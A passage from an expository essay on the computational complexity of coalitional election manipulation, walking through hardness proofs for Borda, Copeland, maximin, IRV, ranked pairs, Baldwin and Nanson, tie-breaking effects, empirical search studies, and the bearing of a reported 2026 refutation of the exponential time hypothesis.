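Suppose the Borda scores from the fixed votes are 3 for a, 9 for b, 8 for c and 4 for d. The jobs for b, c and d then have sizes 6, 5 and 1, and the machines have speeds 1, 2 and 3. The two large jobs have a combined size of 11, and the two fastest machines can process at most 5 per unit of time. The schedule therefore takes at least 11/5 = 2.2 units, so two manipulators cannot succeed. Three can if they all rank a first and d second, two of them rank c third and b last, and the other ranks b third and c last.

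Computer scientists have long known how to find the shortest schedule quickly if one machine may interrupt a job and another may resume it. But the interruptions need not come at whole units of time, and a manipulator cannot change her ranking halfway through a ballot. Xia and colleagues use an algorithm whose schedules switch jobs at no more than m − 2 moments, and they add one manipulator for each, so they need at most m − 2 extra manipulators. For five candidates that is at most three extra votes, which matters little in a large coalition.

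They also showed that no method can guarantee fewer extra manipulators than this if its guarantee comes from a comparison with the ideal schedule. Their example is a rule under which a rival loses a substantial number of points only when ranked last. If votes can be divided, one manipulator can rank each of the m − 1 rivals last for an equal fraction of the ballot. With ordinary ballots, each rival has to be last at least once, so the coalition needs m − 1 manipulators. Under Borda, the greedy method needs at most one extra manipulator, which is a better guarantee whenever there are more than three candidates.

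The number of point values grows with the number of candidates for both Borda and the designed rule, although only as the square root for the designed rule. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's theorem implies that manipulation could not be NP-complete for either rule without this growth, unless P equals NP. If their conjecture about rules of intermediate difficulty is right, scoring rules do not divide cleanly into easy and NP-complete ones for equal votes, although they do for weighted votes.

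## Copeland and maximin: hard from two manipulators on, and sensitive to ties

Copeland and maximin depend only on head-to-head contests. One ballot changes the margin of every contest by exactly one vote. Two ballots change a margin by two votes if they rank the pair in the same order, and leave it unchanged if they rank the pair in opposite orders. Two manipulators can therefore leave a margin unchanged, which a lone manipulator cannot do, and sometimes they can succeed only by doing so.

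Suppose the fixed votes are b > a > c and c > b > a, and two manipulators want a to win alone under Copeland. Each candidate in a tied contest gets α points, where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. Both manipulators rank a first, so a ties with b, beats c and scores 1 + α. They still have to decide how to order b and c.

| Manipulators' order of b and c | Contest between b and c | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
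|---|---|---|---|---|
| both b > c | b wins 3–1 | 1 + α | 1 + α | 0 |
| both c > b | c wins 3–1 | 1 + α | α | 1 |
| opposite orders | 2–2 | 1 + α | 2α | α |

If a tie earns no points, a wins alone only when the two manipulators rank b and c in opposite orders. If a tie earns a positive score, both manipulators can vote a > c > b.

The greedy method works for a single manipulator because both rules meet its four conditions. With two manipulators, it also finds the second ballot whenever the first leaves one that succeeds. The hard part is choosing the first ballot, which determines the contests that the second can still cancel or reinforce. With fifteen candidates, about 87 billion possible first ballots rank candidate a at the top.

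### Maximin and two routes through a network

Xia and colleagues proved that UCM under maximin is NP-complete for every fixed coalition size of two or more, in both the co-winner and the unique-winner version. Their proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding, for given vertices u, u′, v and v′ of a directed graph, whether there are vertex-disjoint paths from u to u′ and from v to v′.

The reduction turns each point into a rival of a. With two manipulators, the fixed votes produce these margins:

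- a trails every rival by 8.
- If an arrow leads from s to t, then t trails s by 6.
- u trails v′ by 8, and v trails u′ by 8.
- All other contests are tied.

Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best. The manipulators rank a first, which cuts its deficits to 6, so a is the only winner exactly when every rival loses to some candidate by 8 or more.

1. If an arrow leads from s to t, then t falls 8 behind s only if both manipulators rank s above t. If they disagree, t stays 6 behind.
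2. u is still at least 8 behind v′ if one or both manipulators rank v′ above u. The same holds for v and u′.
3. Start from any rival and step to one that it trails by 8 or more, then repeat. There are finitely many rivals, so the steps eventually form a loop.
4. A loop made only of arrows is impossible, because both ballots would have to rank a candidate above itself. A loop that includes only one of the two special contests is impossible too, because the manipulator who ranks v′ above u, say, would have the entire loop on her own ballot.
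5. The loop therefore contains both special contests. The rest of it consists of arrows from u to u′ and from v to v′, and these are the two separate routes.

Conversely, the manipulators can build their ballots from two separate routes. If the routes are u → x → u′ and v → y → v′, one manipulator votes a > u > x > u′ > v > y > v′, and the other votes a > v > y > v′ > u > x > u′.

| Candidate | Worst opponent | Margin in the fixed votes | Change from the two ballots | Final margin |
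|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | v′ | −8 | 0, as the ballots disagree | −8 |
| x | u | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| u′ | x | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| v | u′ | −8 | 0, as the ballots disagree | −8 |
| y | v | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| v′ | y | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| a | every rival | −8 | +2 | −6 |

The plan would fail if both routes had to pass through the same point x. Both ballots would then have to rank one of the starting points, say u, above x and x above v′, so neither ballot could rank v′ above u.

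Pairs of fixed votes like those in the Borda proof produce the required margins. Each pair gives one candidate a lead of two over another and leaves every other contest unchanged. The example needs 44 such pairs, or 88 fixed voters. For a coalition of M manipulators, the proof uses larger margins, and M − 1 members cast one of the ballots and the remaining member casts the other. For the co-winner version, Xia and colleagues reduce the deficits between rivals by two votes.

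A coalition that can recruit more members may not need to find the smallest sufficient number of manipulators. *An Algorithm for the Coalitional Manipulation Problem under Maximin* (Zuckerman, Lev and Rosenschein, 2011) gives an efficient method that needs at most 1⅔ times that number, improving on the previous guarantee of twice the number. If the minimum is 300, this method may need up to 500 manipulators, whereas the greedy method for Borda would need at most 301.

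They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a factor below 1½ unless P equals NP. This already follows from the hardness for two manipulators, since such a method would have to return two rather than three whenever two are enough. The same reasoning applies to Borda. The limit does not rule out a method for maximin that needs only one extra manipulator.

### Copeland and the price of a tie

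Copeland was the first rule shown to be easy for one manipulator and hard for two. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2008), in *Copeland Voting*, proved UCM NP-complete for two manipulators for every rational α strictly between 0 and 1 except ½. When the manipulators turn a win into a tie, the winner loses 1 − α points and the loser gains α. The proof differs depending on which amount is larger.

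For α below ½, the hardness proof reduces from exact cover. This problem gives n sets of three elements each, drawn from 3k elements in total, and asks whether some k of the sets together contain every element exactly once. With the sets P = {1, 2, 3}, Q = {3, 4, 5} and R = {4, 5, 6}, the answer is yes, because P and R together contain each of the six elements once. The election has the following candidates and many others who only adjust the scores.

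- **Elements.** Each element candidate can gain α points without overtaking a, which is enough for one tie.
- **Sets.** Each set candidate is 3(1 − α) points ahead of a. It beats its three elements by two votes each, and also beats three "relay" candidates of its own. At least three of these six wins have to become ties.
- **Relays.** A relay that gains α from such a tie has too many points, so its own win over the next relay must become a tie as well. The last relay passes the gain on to a counter candidate, c.
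- **The counter.** c can accept n − k ties.

A set candidate that does not tie with all three of its elements must tie with a relay, which leaves c with one fewer tie. At most n − k sets can do this, so at least k sets tie with all three of their elements. Since each of the 3k elements can have only one such tie, there are exactly k of these sets and no two share an element, so they form an exact cover.

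In the example, the manipulators cast these ballots, with each set's relays in a suitable order:

- a > c > relays of Q > Q > elements > P > R > relays of P and R
- a > elements > P > R > relays of P and R > c > relays of Q > Q

Both ballots rank the elements above P and R, which produces the six ties of the cover. Both also rank c above Q's relays and those relays above Q, so Q loses its surplus through them. The ballots rank Q and the elements in opposite orders, and likewise c and the relays of P and R, so those contests keep their results, as required.

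For α above ½, turning a win into a tie gives the loser more points than it takes from the winner, so the relays would not work. Faliszewski and colleagues instead start from a version of satisfiability in which each clause has three variables, exactly one of which must be true.

The method does not cover α = 0 or α = 1. The paper relates this gap to an easier problem, in which a briber can change a voter's preference between any two candidates separately, even if the voter's preferences then form a cycle. This problem can be solved efficiently at α = 0 and α = 1, so a hardness proof for these values has to use the fact that each manipulator must submit a consistent ranking.

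The same three researchers found such a proof in 2010, again starting from exact cover. According to Menton and Singh, before the manipulators vote, each element candidate is one point ahead of candidate a, an adversary c is n − k points ahead of a, and each set candidate is three points behind a. The element candidates and c must lose their leads in contests against the set candidates, but no set candidate may overtake a. Taking n − k points from c uses up n − k of the sets. The remaining k sets must take a point from each of the 3k elements, which they can do only if they form an exact cover.

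### Half a point for a tie

These proofs do not cover α = ½, the usual value. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026), for example, uses "Copeland" without qualification for the version that gives half a point for a tie.

Published tables differ on this case. Menton and Singh put a question mark next to it. Conitzer and Walsh mark it as polynomial for two or more manipulators, and a table in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) has the same entry for Copeland. But the text of Conitzer and Walsh's chapter lists Copeland among the rules that become hard with two manipulators. For the Copeland row, they cite the 2008 paper, which excludes ½, and the work of Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang on elections with few candidates. Neither gives a polynomial-time algorithm for an unlimited number of candidates.

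*Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) lists Copeland as NP-complete with two manipulators for every rational α except ½, and *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) makes the same exception. No proof in either direction appears to have come out since, so the problem at α = ½ is open for two or more manipulators. It is in P for a single manipulator and, by the counting argument, for any fixed number of candidates.

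At α = ½, turning a win into a tie takes half a point from the winner and gives half a point to the loser. Every contest therefore distributes one point in total, and the imbalance that the 2008 proofs rely on disappears. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* adds that such proofs are generally difficult to find because manipulators may submit any ranking, so the fixed votes have to supply nearly all the structure.

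If the number of voters is odd, no pairwise contest can end in a tie, so all versions of Copeland are the same rule. A hardness proof that used only elections with an odd number of voters would therefore also cover α = ½. But the existing proofs rely on elections with an even number of voters, in which the manipulators can create or preserve ties.

### How ties change the answer

Ties complicate Menton and Singh's case for equal votes, since a rule's name often leaves open what happens when candidates tie.

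The effect is clearest with weighted votes and three candidates, where Faliszewski and colleagues classified every version of Copeland.

| What a must achieve | Tie worth 0 | Tie worth between 0 and 1 | Tie worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a win or a tie for first | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| a win alone | NP-complete | P | P |

The example at the start of this section explains part of the bottom row if each of its two fixed votes has weight 6 and the manipulators have weights 8, 2 and 2. If a tie earns nothing, a wins alone only if b and c tie, which would require the coalition to split its weight 6–6. These weights cannot be split that way. If a tie earns something, a wins alone when all three manipulators vote a > c > b.

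For the top row, change the fixed votes to b > c > a and c > b > a, again with a weight of 6 each. Then a can at best tie both rivals, for a score of 2α. If b or c beats the other, the winner of that contest scores 1 + α, which is more than 2α unless α is 1. So the manipulators again need an even split, this time for every α below 1. *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (2015) calls it unusual for the difficulty to depend on whether a may share first place. The earlier finding that weighted Copeland elections become hard to manipulate only at four candidates holds when a tie is worth half a point and the candidate must win alone. If a tie for first is enough, they are hard to manipulate with three.

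With equal votes and two manipulators, by contrast, the problem is NP-complete for every value of α whose complexity is known. The value of a tie can still matter in other problems with equal votes. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) studies whether a given party can win when each party chooses one candidate to run. With only two voters, deciding this under Copeland is easy if a tie is worth a full point and NP-hard if it is worth any less.

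Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon point out in *Ties Matter* that the greedy method works for a single manipulator whenever a fixed order of the candidates breaks ties for first place. They then allow any efficiently computable tie-breaking rule that depends only on which candidates have tied. Some of these rules make Borda, maximin or Copeland hard for one voter to manipulate, but plurality stays easy under all of them.

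A random draw is a more familiar way to settle a tie. Obraztsova and colleagues model this case by giving each candidate a value and letting the manipulator maximize the expected value of the winner. They found efficient algorithms for all scoring rules, and for maximin if the manipulator values one candidate at 1 and everyone else at 0. In the follow-up *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking*, Obraztsova and Elkind proved that the problem is NP-complete for one manipulator under maximin with general values, and under Copeland for every α, including ½.

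In this Copeland election, the voter cannot stop a candidate w, whom she dislikes, from at least tying for first place. She can only raise some of her friends to the same score. If r of them reach it, a random draw among the tied candidates elects a friend with probability r/(r + 1). Some pairs of friends are tied head to head before she votes, and a friend reaches w's score only by winning all of its tied contests. Two friends who are tied with each other therefore cannot both reach w's score.

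To get the best odds, she has to find the largest group of friends with no two tied, which is the NP-hard maximum independent set problem. If five friends form a ring in which each is tied with both neighbours, she can lift at most two, and w loses the draw with probability 2/3. The value of α makes no difference, because her vote breaks every tied contest.

In the maximin election, the voter wants anyone but w to win. She can lift a rival to w's score only by ranking that rival above every opponent who narrowly beats it, so rivals who beat one another in a loop cannot all reach that score. Finding the largest group of rivals without such a loop is also NP-hard.

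One can again reply that the tie-breaking convention is part of the rule, so a test is not defective if it gives different results for Copeland with random tie-breaking and Copeland with a fixed tie-breaking order. Obraztsova and colleagues define a voting rule this way, as one procedure that returns the tied candidates and another that picks one of them.

This reply is convincing for the value of a tied contest and for the final draw, since an organization can write both into its statutes and voters can read them in advance. But one learns little from a result for "Copeland" without knowing which version of the rule it covers. A random draw changes the manipulator's task as well as the rule. UCM concerns one named candidate, a. Under a draw, a has some chance of winning exactly when it finishes first, alone or tied, and is certain to win exactly when it finishes first alone. For a single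 manipulating voter, the greedy method determines whether either outcome can be achieved. The hard cases arise because the voter also cares which other candidates are in the tie.

The reply is weakest for the choice between the co-winner and unique-winner versions. The co-winner version settles every tie for the coalition's candidate a, and the unique-winner version settles every tie against a. No statute does either. A real tie-breaking order favours a over some rivals and not others, so it falls between the two versions. The choice doesn't affect the complexity result for maximin with two or more equally weighted manipulators, where both versions are NP-complete, or for Schulze, where both are in P.

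## Rules that are hard even for a single manipulator

Copeland, maximin and Borda become hard to manipulate only when two voters have to coordinate their ballots. Under a few other rules, manipulation is NP-complete even for a single unweighted voter. Neither weights nor coordination can cause this hardness, so these results best fit Menton and Singh's idea of a pure test. The table lists the dates that Conitzer and Walsh report and the problem each proof reduces from.

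| Rule | Year | Proof starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order Copeland | 1989 | satisfiability |
| IRV | 1991 | exact cover |
| Ranked pairs | 2009 | satisfiability |
| Baldwin and Nanson | 2011 | exact cover |

Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, recounting after each removal. Nanson's rule removes all candidates below the average Borda score at once and then recounts. The winner is easy to compute under all five rules.

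### How a higher place can cost a candidate the election

The greedy method starts by ranking a first, which can already be a mistake under IRV. Suppose there are ten fixed votes: four a > b > c, three b > a > c and three c > b > a. When two candidates tie for last place, the one later in the alphabet drops out. An eleventh voter wants a to win.

| Her ballot | First places for a, b, c | Drops out | Final count | Winner |
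|---|---|---|---|---|
| c > a > b | 4, 3, 4 | b | a beats c 7–4 | a |
| a > c > b | 5, 3, 3 | c | b beats a 6–5 | b |
| a > b > c | 5, 3, 3 | c | b beats a 6–5 | b |

If she moves a from second place to first and changes nothing else, a loses. Her vote was keeping c in the race, and a beats c easily. Without her vote, c is eliminated and c's three ballots pass to b. The greedy method puts a first, finds that b wins however she ranks the other candidates, and wrongly reports that she cannot elect a.

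John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulating IRV is NP-complete. They also proved that it is NP-complete to recognise when an IRV election violates monotonicity, and suggested that voters might find this flaw less threatening because it is hard to exploit.

With three candidates, the eleventh voter can try all six ballots. With many candidates, she has to decide in each round whom to keep in the race, and each decision changes the later ones.

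### How an IRV election can encode exact cover

Bartholdi and Orlin's proof, which Menton and Singh retell, turns an exact cover puzzle into an IRV election with one manipulator. The election below follows the proof's plan but uses different numbers. Its sets are those of the Copeland example, P = {1, 2, 3}, Q = {3, 4, 5} and R = {4, 5, 6}. As before, n (the number of sets) is 3, k (the number of sets an exact cover needs) is 2, and the only exact cover is P and R.

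The manipulator wants a to win, and a's main rival is w. Each element is a candidate, and so is a "counter", which limits how many sets she can choose. Each set has five candidates of its own:

- a yes switch and a no switch, which her ballot controls;
- an element store and a counter store, which hold ballots that can rescue the elements or the counter;
- a collector, which takes ballots that must not reach w too early.

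| Candidate | First places | Where the ballots go if the candidate drops out |
|---|---|---|
| a | 60 | anywhere |
| w | 59 | a |
| each element | 57 | w |
| counter | 57 | w |
| each collector | 60 | w |
| element store of P, Q, R | 41, 45, 49 | 3 to each element of the set, the rest to the counter store |
| counter store of P, Q, R | 41, 45, 49 | 3 to the counter, the rest to the element store |
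| yes switch of P, Q, R | 40, 44, 48 | 2 to the no switch, 1 to the element store, the rest to the collector |
| no switch of P, Q, R | 40, 44, 48 | 2 to the yes switch, 1 to the counter store, the rest to the collector |

Every fixed ballot, except the 60 that put a first, ranks the candidates that the table names for it above w, and w directly above a. The switches' ballots also rank the collector above w. So a cannot gain any fixed ballots until w has dropped out, and w must drop out before a, the counter and all the elements.

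The switches and stores have the fewest first-place votes, so they are eliminated first, starting with those of P. Suppose the manipulator ranks P's yes switch first.

| Stage | Yes switch | No switch | Element store | Counter store | Drops out next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her ballot added | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 | no switch |
| After the no switch | 43 | – | 41 | 42 | element store |
| After the element store | 43 | – | – | 74 | yes switch |

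The manipulator's single vote decides which switch drops out. That switch passes one ballot to the counter store, which leaves the element store in last place. When the element store drops out, elements 1, 2 and 3 get three ballots each and rise from 57 to 60. The counter store receives the other 32 ballots and is safe for a long time. The yes switch then has 43 first places, one fewer than Q's switches, so it drops out too. The manipulator's ballot passes to the next name on it, which can be one of Q's switches.

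If she instead ranks a set's no switch above its yes switch, the counter store drops out, the counter gains three ballots, and the elements of that set gain none. Her ranking therefore chooses yes or no for each set in turn. One ballot is enough for all the sets because it moves to her next remaining choice whenever one of her switches drops out.

The manipulator should vote yes for P, no for Q and yes for R, and then list a. After nine rounds, the counter and every element each have 60 first places, a has 61 and w has 59. Then w drops out and its 59 ballots pass to a, giving a 120. After that, every ballot whose candidate drops out ends up with a, and a wins.

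Other answers fail for one of two reasons:

- **An element is missing.** If she says yes to P and Q only, element 6 stays at 57. It has 58 at most, even if her own ballot passes to it, and w has 59. So element 6 drops out first and its ballots pass to w, which now has at least 116. Candidate a is stuck at 61 or fewer, because all the other voters prefer w.
- **She chose too many sets.** If she says yes to all three, every element is safe, but the counter gets nothing. It drops out with 57 or 58 first places, and its ballots also go to w.

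She must therefore cover all six elements with at most two sets, and since each set has three elements, she needs two sets that do not overlap. She faces the same constraint if her ballot begins with a candidate other than a switch. For each set, one of the two stores must still drop out in the first nine rounds, and only one can, because its ballots then transfer to the other.

The same construction works for any puzzle. With n sets, a and each collector have 20n first places. w has one fewer than a, each element has three fewer, and the counter has 3(n − k) fewer. Each switch of set i has 12n + 4i first places, and each of its stores has one more. The number of fixed ballots grows roughly as n², so the translation is efficient. The manipulator has 2ⁿ combinations of answers to consider, and a fast way of finding the right one would also solve exact cover quickly. Menton and Singh point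 out that even filling the first n places on the ballot is NP-hard.

### Second-order Copeland and ranked pairs

Bartholdi and colleagues started their 1989 proof from a version of satisfiability in which every condition contains three variables and every variable appears in four conditions. The election has one candidate for each condition, two for each variable x ("x" and "not x"), and many others who only adjust the scores. The fixed votes decide every contest by two votes, except that x and not x are tied, so the manipulator can settle only the tied contests. Among the variable candidates, a condition's candidate has beaten only the three that appear in the condition. It is 3 points behind candidate a, and it draws level if all three win their tied contests. Candidate a therefore wins alone only if, for every condition, at least one of the three loses. If we count a variable candidate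 as true when it loses, a ballot that makes a win alone gives a solution to the satisfiability problem.

In this election, a and all the condition candidates tie for first place under ordinary Copeland. The proof therefore also shows that Copeland is hard for one voter to manipulate when the second-order score is used only to break ties, although it is easy with a fixed tie-breaking order. Bartholdi and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a chess tournament, where it can be hard for a team to work out which last-round results would help its player when tie-breaks will decide the winner.

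For ranked pairs, Xia and colleagues give the contests margins of 30, 20, 10 or 0. One ballot changes a margin of 20 to 21 or 19, which is enough to change the order in which the rule locks in results. Each condition has a candidate Q, who loses to a by 30, and a candidate Q′, who beats a by 20. The manipulator ranks a first, so the margin of Q′ over a falls to 19. Candidate a wins only if, for every condition, the rule discards the win of Q′ over a because locked results already form a chain from a through Q to Q′.

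Each variable in the condition offers one such chain. Every link in it has a margin of 30 except one, such as x over not x, which has a margin of 20. If the manipulator ranks x above not x, that margin rises to 21 and the chain is complete in time. If she ranks x below not x, the margin falls to 19, and the win of Q′ over a may be locked in first. A condition that contains "not x" uses a different weak link, and one ballot cannot strengthen both that link and x over not x. She therefore cannot treat x as true in one condition and false in another, so her ballot must satisfy the whole puzzle.

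The proof also works for any fixed number of manipulators above one, after small changes to the margins. Under Borda, the smallest sufficient coalition size can always be approximated to within one member, but under ranked pairs even a rough approximation is computationally hard. Xia, Zuckerman and colleagues describe this result as one of "extreme" hardness.

Moving a candidate up a ballot can hurt that candidate under IRV but never under ranked pairs, so this flaw cannot be the only source of hardness. Under all these rules, the order of two candidates far down the ballot can decide who survives a round, how much a candidate's score counts, or which result is locked in, and that changes later steps of the count.

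Having many rounds does not by itself make a rule hard to manipulate, though. A knockout cup also has many rounds, but a coalition can solve the two halves of its schedule separately. Under IRV, which candidates face each other in a later round depends on all the earlier rounds.

### Borda with eliminations

Unlike Borda, Baldwin's and Nanson's rules always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Davies and colleagues report that the University of Melbourne, the University of Adelaide and the State of Michigan have used rules of this kind. Under both rules, as under IRV, moving a candidate up a ballot can make that candidate lose.

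The proof for Baldwin's rule reduces from exact cover, again with one candidate for each set and one for each element. Before the manipulator votes, a has the lowest score, 1 point behind each set candidate and m points behind each element candidate, where m is the number of candidates. One ballot can change the difference between two scores by at most m − 1 points, so the manipulator can move a past the set candidates but not past the element candidates.

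1. She ranks a first and the sets of her cover at the bottom, so one of these set candidates drops out first.
2. Each of its three elements then loses 2m points relative to a, falls behind and drops out.
3. Each element that drops out takes m points from the lead of a blocker, b, who started m points ahead of a for every element. So b falls to a's level only when all the elements have gone.
4. Each element that drops out also adds 2m points to the lead of every remaining set that contains it. A set that overlaps one already used is therefore too far ahead of a to drop out before b.

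The sets that drop out before b thus form an exact cover. In the last round, the fixed votes are tied between a and its final opponent, and the manipulator's ballot elects a.

Nanson's rule needs fewer rounds. In the first round, a set candidate can fall below the average score only if the manipulator ranks it in her last k places, where k is again the number of sets in a cover. An element drops out in the second round only if a set containing it dropped out in the first. If any element remains in the third round, a is below the average and loses. The manipulator must therefore fill her last k places with an exact cover.

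Adding eliminations to Borda thus takes manipulation by one voter from easy to NP-complete. With weighted votes, eliminations can also make manipulation easier. Davies and colleagues show that with weighted votes and three candidates, Borda and Baldwin are NP-hard to manipulate, but Nanson is easy. If a coalition can manipulate a three-candidate Nanson election, it can do so with all members casting the same ballot, so it never has to split its weight between different ballots. Nanson becomes NP-hard to manipulate with four candidates.

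### Searching for the ballot anyway

Even when a problem is NP-complete, a search may still finish in reasonable time. Coleman and Teague (2007), in *On The Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, show that manipulating IRV is hard only when both the number of voters and the number of candidates can grow, and give algorithms for when either is fixed.

STV manipulation is easier to compute when there are few voters. Candidates whom nobody ranks first are eliminated without any ballots being transferred, which leaves at most n + k candidates if there are n fixed voters and k manipulators. Borda does not simplify in this way, and manipulating it is NP-complete with five voters.

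When the number of candidates m is small, the coalition can try all m! elimination orders. For a given order, it knows how many fixed ballots each remaining candidate holds in each round, so it only has to work out how many of its members should support each candidate. This takes about m!(n + mk) steps. With ten candidates, a thousand fixed voters and ten manipulators, that is about four billion steps, which a computer can manage. With twenty candidates, it is about 3 × 10²¹.

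Conitzer and colleagues found a much faster method for a single manipulator, which takes about n · 1.62ᵐ steps. She follows the count and postpones each decision on her ballot until it matters. While her ballot is not yet committed to any candidate, she considers the candidate d who would be eliminated without her vote.

- If d would drop out even with her vote, she has nothing to decide in this round.
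- If her vote would save d, there are two cases to explore. She can let d go, and her ballot stays uncommitted. Or she can put d next on her ballot, so that someone else drops out instead. Her ballot is then tied to d until d drops out, so she has no decision to make in the next round.

One case leaves m − 1 candidates to choose among, and the other leaves at most m − 2. The number of cases therefore grows no faster than the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the previous two. These grow by a factor of about 1.618 per step, hence the 1.62. For 20 candidates, 1.62ᵐ is about 15,500, while there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ballots. The 24-candidate election built from P, Q and R would need at most about 107,000 cases.

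Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, made this search faster. His version abandons a case as soon as the manipulator's candidate is eliminated, and it stops at the first ballot that works. He compared the two methods on elections with as many voters as candidates, where every voter's ranking was random.

| Candidates and voters | Cases explored, 1.62ᵐ method | Cases explored, Walsh's method | Time, 1.62ᵐ method | Time, Walsh's method |
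|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 570 | 55 | 0.6 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 64 | 14,676 | 963 | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 128 | 8,429,800 | 159,221 | 1.8 hours | 3 minutes |

These are averages, measured on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. For 128 candidates, 1.62ᵐ is more than 10²⁶, so even the older method took far less time than its worst case.

Walsh then used the faster method to test when one voter could make a randomly chosen candidate win. He varied the numbers of candidates and voters in powers of two up to 128 and generated 1,000 elections for each combination. He broke ties in the manipulator's favor.

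- **Random votes.** Under Impartial Culture, the search grew by about 0.8% for each extra candidate when the number of voters stayed fixed. The manipulator had a good chance of success only when there were few voters and few candidates. The search became long only when there were many of both, and then she could almost never change the result.
- **Votes that tend to agree.** Walsh also drew votes from the urn model that Davies and colleagues used in their Borda tests. The search grew by only about 0.1% per candidate. Single-peaked votes gave very similar results.
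- **Real votes.** He sampled from the rankings that ten teams of scientists gave to 32 possible trajectories for a NASA Mariner spacecraft, and from the votes of a hiring committee at the University of California at Irvine. With up to 128 candidates and voters, the computation was again easy.

The 0.8% figure understates the growth in the table, where the number of voters rises along with the number of candidates. Between 64 and 128 candidates, the number of cases that Walsh's method explored grew 165-fold, or about 8% per extra candidate, which is still exponential but far below 62%.

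Coleman and Teague tested a quick heuristic for manipulating IRV and concluded that it would not usually be effective. Walsh's results are compatible with theirs because his method can backtrack and undo earlier choices. He concluded that a single manipulator needs only limited backtracking to find a ballot that works or prove that none exists.

Larger coalitions are less well understood. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (Walsh 2009), an earlier version of the study, left open whether a coalition's ballots are hard to compute in practice. In 2010 Walsh tested coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot, so the single-voter method could treat them as one weighted voter. With as many candidates as fixed voters, a coalition of about √n members could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. The search took longest for smaller coalitions, which seldom succeeded,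 and shortened as the coalition grew.

But casting identical ballots can waste votes. Suppose h has 10 first places, and b and c have 9 each. If either b or c drops out, that candidate's ballots pass to h. Four manipulators who want to stop h can give two first places each to b and c, and h drops out with 10 votes to their 11 each. If all four support b, c drops out and h wins by 19 to 13. Walsh's coalitions could not split their votes this way, so his tests may have missed elections that a coalition could have changed by doing so. The tests also do not measure how long it would take to find the right split.

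## What a hardness result says about ordinary elections

The table below lists the UCM results so far for elections with any number of candidates. In the last column, the size of the coalition is part of the input, so a rule that is hard for one manipulator is also hard there.

| Rule | One manipulator | Two or more manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy |
| Veto | easy | easy |
| k-approval | easy | easy |
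| Bucklin | easy | easy |
| Plurality with runoff | easy | easy |
| Knockout cup, with a known schedule | easy | easy |
| Schulze | easy | easy |
| Borda | easy | NP-complete |
| Black | easy | NP-complete |
| Maximin | easy | NP-complete |
| Copeland | easy | NP-complete, but open if a tie earns half a point |
| Second-order Copeland | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| IRV | NP-complete | NP-complete |
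| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Baldwin | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nanson | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Conitzer and Walsh report that, like Borda, it becomes hard to manipulate with two manipulators.

An NP-completeness proof establishes too little for the table to rank the rules from least to most secure. By the counting argument for equal voters, every problem in the table is easy once the number of candidates is fixed. Even when the number of candidates is not fixed, one family of difficult elections is enough for a proof, however strange those elections are.

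Conitzer and Walsh illustrate this with a construction that treats the candidates' names as numbers and uses them to choose the voting rule. Suppose it chooses IRV if every number is even and plurality otherwise. Manipulating this combined rule is NP-complete, because the hardness proof for IRV still works when all the candidates have even numbers. But if ten candidates receive their numbers at random, the rule uses plurality in 1,023 out of 1,024 elections on average, and a coalition can then easily work out how to vote.

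Calling manipulation "hard" also assumes that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. In *Open No More*, a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, Fortnow (2026) discussed 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI had released the night before. They included several major results in theoretical computer science, but he noted that none of them brought the question of P and NP any closer to an answer.

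### The exponential time hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, an NP-complete problem need not take exponential time. A method that took n to the power log₂ n steps would be slower than any polynomial-time method for large n. But for n = 64 it would take about 69 billion steps, while a method that took 2ⁿ steps would take about 18 billion billion.

Many researchers therefore made a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which every condition contains three variables. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some puzzles with n variables.

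OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted ETH in October 2026, using algorithms found by their AI models and computer-checked proofs. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's method takes at most 2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)) steps for some constant C, up to a polynomial factor. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, though very slowly.

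The refutation of ETH changes nothing in the table, because the hardness of the NP-complete problems there depends on P differing from NP, not on ETH. The new methods still take more than polynomial time. The refutation does remove a possible argument that manipulating IRV takes time exponential in the number of candidates. The IRV proof turns an exact cover puzzle with n sets into an election with at most 8n + 3 candidates, so this bound would follow if exact cover needed time exponential in n. But exact cover translates into 3-SAT with a number of variables proportional to n, so it no longer needs exponential time, and neither does manipulating the elections that the proof builds from it.

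The refutation gives no faster way to manipulate elections in general. A coalition would have to translate its own problem into 3-SAT, and Fortnow points out that such translations often add too many variables. The traveling salesman problem, for example, still takes about 2ⁿ steps. A direct translation of UCM also needs too many variables. There are m! possible ballots, so describing one takes at least log₂(m!) yes-or-no variables, which grows roughly as m log m. With that many variables, the bound for OpenAI's method grows faster than the bounds for existing searches, which are 1.62ᵐ for one manipulator under IRV and 4ᵐ for two under Borda. A cleverer translation might do better, so it remains open whether manipulating these rules takes exponential time.

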